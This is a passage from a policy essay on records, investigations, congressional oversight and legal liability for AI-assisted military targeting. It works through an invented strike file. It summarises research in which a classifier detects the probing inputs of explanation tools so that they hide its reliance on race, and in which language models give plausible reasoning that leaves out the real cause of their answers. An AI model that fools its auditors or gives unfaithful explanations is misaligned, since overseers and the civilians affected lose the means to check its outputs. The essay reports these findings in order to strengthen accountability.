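No entry in the file explains how the model arrived at 87. Engineers have tools for this, most of which change the inputs and measure how the output changes. They can be very useful. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad program that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of the 27 students who saw its results trusted it, but only three did after a tool highlighted the snow.

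But an explanation can be misleading even when the tool that produces it works as intended. Software might give a man 20 points to start with and add 67 if his phone has either called a militant's phone or been in the same place as one. A man who has done both scores 87. A tool that removes one fact at a time will report that neither matters, because the score stays at 87 each time. Another common method, based on Shapley values, averages each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added, and credits each with half of the 67 points. An officer who reads that and then learns that the calls were to the man's brother would expect the score to fall to about 53 without them, but it would stay at 87.

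A supplier could also deceive the explanation tools. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built a classifier that decided by race, yet two popular tools attributed its decisions to a harmless feature. The classifier detected the artificial inputs that the tools used for probing and used the harmless feature to classify them.

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which makes the explanations more persuasive but no more reliable. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions and produced plausible reasoning for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. An analyst who asks a chatbot why a building is on a list may also get a plausible explanation that omits the real reason.

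In the invented file, a good explanation might show that "three reports" added 30 points to the man's score, but only references to the original sources can show that two of those reports came from the same informant. Testing can show that 40% of people with similar scores are civilians, but not which ones. Traceable sources are worth more to the officer than an explanation, because the officer can check them and they may clear this particular man. The legal adviser and the weapons reviewer need tests most, because they have to judge the whole system. Explanations are most valuable to engineers, who can use them to find out that a model relies on snow, or on whether someone has a brother, before anyone uses the model.

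### Investigators and courts

Customary law requires states to investigate possible war crimes by their forces, and Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to report breaches. Neither rule specifies what an investigator may see, and a military investigator can usually see whatever the commander who ordered the inquiry makes available. The ICRC recommends reviews after every kind of use, not only after disasters. These reviews should examine how reliable the output was and how users responded to it. The force should be able to suspend the system until developers have fixed, retested and reviewed it.

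Aviation offers a model for investigating mistaken strikes. Air accident investigators can usually work out what happened because the law requires airlines to carry flight recorders. They look for causes and leave blame to others, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. After a crash, the US Air Force already holds a confidential safety investigation and a separate one that can support legal action. Armed forces could also hold two separate investigations after a mistaken strike.

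Israel's Supreme Court went further than most courts in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*. It held that the army must have well-founded information about a person's identity and activities before it attacks, and that the army bears a heavy burden of proof. The army may not kill if a less harmful means, such as arrest, is available. After each attack, a thorough and independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person, and the circumstances of the attack. In appropriate cases, the state should compensate innocent civilians who were harmed.

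The judgment did not set out what records the army must keep, but the investigation it requires would be impossible without them. That investigation could also come years later, as with the commission on the 2002 attack that killed Salah Shehade and 14 bystanders, which did not report until 2011. Software updated every four weeks would go through more than 100 versions in nine years, and investigators could reproduce a score only if the army had kept the right version and the data it used. The judges were considering a policy of individually planned killings. An army that strikes thousands of people in a few months could hardly investigate each death in depth, but it could investigate every credible report of a mistake and a random sample of the remaining strikes.

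Good records can help both a court and the officer whose decision it reviews, as a German case shows. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an airstrike near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. Many civilians died. Klein had relied on an informant, whom his staff contacted at least seven times and who repeatedly said that only insurgents were present. German prosecutors closed the case because they accepted that Klein had believed this. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found their investigation adequate. The prosecutors did not have to rely on Klein's account alone, because they had recordings of the radio traffic and thermal images from the aircraft. If Klein had relied on a score, they would also have needed a record of what his screen showed that night.

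Many cases never reach the point where a judge reviews the records. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit over the American bombing of a Sudanese medicine factory because it considered the decision to attack a political question. For such a decision to be reviewed, the records would have to go to someone other than a judge.

### Congress, the public and the double black box

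Congress can require information from the Pentagon as a condition of funding, but it first has to know what to ask for. During the war with Iran, NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that House defense committee leaders did not know how the military was using AI in the campaign. In September 2026, three senior senators asked for investigations into reports that AI had failed during military and intelligence work. They feared that people could die because of bad data or falsehoods that AI had made up (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

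In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks uses that term for the difficulty these lawmakers face. She describes national security as one black box, because the government classifies so much of it, and AI as a second box inside the first. The public relies on surrogates such as congressional committees, courts, government lawyers and inspectors general to look into the first box. Those surrogates may now obtain the documents and still find that neither they nor the officials they question can understand how a recommendation was produced. Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's book on the subject for Lawfare, thinks it amply demonstrates the problem.

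Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk uses with a framework statute modelled on the one for covert action, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. If Congress cannot agree on that, she suggests regular reports, like those it already gets on offensive cyber operations. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. The staff may matter most, because the committee has to understand what a reported error rate measures. Congress could learn a good deal without seeing individual strike files if it were told how often an output decided a case that was otherwise open, how often commanders waived an alert, and how many people in a random sample of each list turned out to be civilians.

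Some of this may soon become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would create a repository of failures by autonomous weapons and military AI. The House version would create an AI incident reporting programme and require the revised directive to cover traceability and auditing. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the text that the full House had passed with the committee's. The two chambers still have to agree on a single bill. According to Just Security, most of the earlier Senate proposals are better at recording technical failures than harm to civilians. If the repository has the same weakness, it might leave out civilian deaths caused by software that worked as designed.

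The public is entitled to much less. Since 2018 a US law has required the Pentagon to report every year on civilian deaths from its operations, but not on what part software played in them. Reporters can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the government refuses. The *New York Times* obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties this way, and in 2021 used them to show that the same kinds of mistake recurred. Officials had blacked out secrets in the documents, but enough remained to show the pattern. Guyot and Moyes want states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results. An armed force could publish both without revealing the evidence against any individual.

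### Secrets, suppliers and the enemy

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of a strike file secret, including the safety of informants. If fighters learn that changing phones often raises their scores, they will keep their old phones, and the software will go on flagging civilians who do not know to do the same. But these reasons do not apply equally to everything in the file. An enemy can learn almost nothing about avoiding detection from a published error rate, and last year's threshold is of little use to someone hiding today.

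Reviewers with security clearances can see the parts of a file that must stay secret. Britain already has a similar arrangement for surveillance, where the judges who approve warrants work under a commissioner who can consult a panel of technology experts. British courts also use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. Similar reviewers for targeting would need to choose the files themselves. If one file in 50 had a serious gap, a reviewer who drew 150 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whereas a reviewer who saw only files picked by the command might never find any. Cleared reviewers can become too close to the people they check, which fixed terms would help prevent. They also cannot tell the public much, but publishing an annual count of the failures they found would help.

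An armed force can also keep a file secret and still let a later reviewer check that nobody has rewritten it. On the day of the strike, the force computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter, and deposits the hash with a court or a foreign ally. If a reviewer opens the file years later and computes the same hash, the file has not changed since the deposit.

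Another obstacle is that suppliers may hold some of the records. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that many AI products need constant monitoring and updates while forces are using them. Forces without enough technical knowledge may also depend on the supplier's advice during operations. If the model runs on the company's servers and the company replaces it, it may be impossible to reproduce the score of 87. A ministry can avoid this by signing a contract that lets it own the logs, receive the test results and keep a copy of every version used in an attack. A reviewer with security clearance can inspect the company's code on its premises, so the company can still keep the code from competitors.

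Deeks counts technology companies among those who might check the government, along with foreign allies who share its intelligence. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that companies are a limited check. Anthropic refused to give unrestricted access to its models because it feared their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully automated attacks. The Pentagon would not let it impose conditions, declared it a supply-chain risk and turned to its competitor OpenAI. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) see the central issue as who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits of such systems. A company can refuse to sell, but it is poorly placed to review individual attacks.

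### Calls for a halt

Some organisations want armed forces not to use these systems until better rules exist. In March 2026 Guyot and Moyes called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations. Besides traceability, they want people to have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems. In June Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". It would end once states had ensured, among other things, that the systems do not use unlawfully gathered or unreliable data, that the speed and number of attacks stay within what users can handle, and that every system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

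The main objection to a halt is that it would also stop uses that protect civilians. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* quotes Ezekannagha, who argues that the existing rules still apply and that properly used AI can strengthen compliance "by improving target validation, reducing uncertainty". Guyot and Moyes reply that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the harm seen in real wars, where so far they find more attacks and little human evaluation. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* also describes a gap between the claims and the practice, but proposes building accountability into design, targeting and legal reviews.

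Guyot and Moyes are right that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to use the systems. But their comparison is incomplete, because the alternative to flawed software is the older way of choosing targets, which led to strikes on an embassy in Belgrade and an aid worker in Kabul. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which is worse. Halting only the software that proposes targets would lose fewer of the benefits, since forces could keep using programs that warn them about schools and clinics.

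Military critics also doubt that careful procedures would survive a larger war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the commentator Deptula argues that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful against an opponent such as China, because of the pace and scale of the fighting. This is a reasonable objection to deliberating at length over each target, but a less persuasive objection to keeping records, since software can do that at any speed.

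A moratorium would also be hard to verify. An air force could keep using its lists and claim that analysts made the real decisions, and outsiders could not check that claim without the kind of file described above. States that want a halt therefore need the records as much as states that oppose one. A requirement that every system be explainable may also test for the wrong thing. A supplier could meet it with a tool that produces plausible explanations, while a well-tested system with traceable sources but no such tool would fail.

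### Who is responsible when records are missing

A Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with people, naming the human operator first. If the system logs only who pressed the button, the operator may be the only person anyone can hold responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the rest. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that targeting errors usually come from a series of linked faults by people and machines, so accountability should extend to the whole system. That is possible only if each person in the series leaves a record. In the invented file, the officer who lowered the threshold to 85 may be more to blame than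 the major, but a reviewer would need that officer's name and reasons to judge this.

By contrast, missing records can protect senior commanders. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them. A civilian superior can be liable only if they knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Among other things, the warrants allege that as civilian superiors they were responsible for intentional attacks on the civilian population. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) explains that the court would have to assess whether particular attacks violated the principle of distinction. If software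 had a role in an attack, the prosecutor would need the evidence behind the target's listing and proof of what information had reached senior leaders.

The crimes themselves normally require intent and knowledge, and Chatham House, the London institute, observes that digital systems can help to prove intent. A log showing that a commander read a 40% error rate and left the threshold unchanged would be strong evidence of knowledge. Without the log, the commander can say that nobody reported the error rate, and the prosecutor has to prove otherwise. A missing log would also hurt a careful commander accused of a reckless strike, who could not show what the screen had displayed. A commander who knows that staff keep no records and lets the attacks continue might also be failing in the duty to prevent and report breaches, though no court has yet decided this about targeting software.

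States have less to gain from losing records. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may owe compensation for violations, whether or not anyone can identify the guilty officer. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, over British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed a victim state "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence" when the other state controls the evidence. That case concerned control over territory, and the court still required inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt. But the reasoning applies at least as well to a strike file, which only the attacking state can have kept.

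The law is much less settled for suppliers. The International Criminal Court can try a company's managers and engineers but not the company. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* describes how far criminal liability can extend beyond the person who commits the act. Someone who aids a crime under the Rome Statute must normally act for the purpose of facilitating it, and few software vendors have that purpose. ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), an article on its law and policy blog, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could still be liable. Liability probably becomes more likely the more they take part in operations. An engineer who retunes the model during a war, after hearing how many civilians it has listed, knows far more about its effects than one who delivered it years before.

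What a contractor knew also matters in civil suits. American law protects a military contractor from claims over a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known only to the contractor. A supplier that noticed its software was listing ambulance drivers as targets could lose that protection if it had no record of warning the government.
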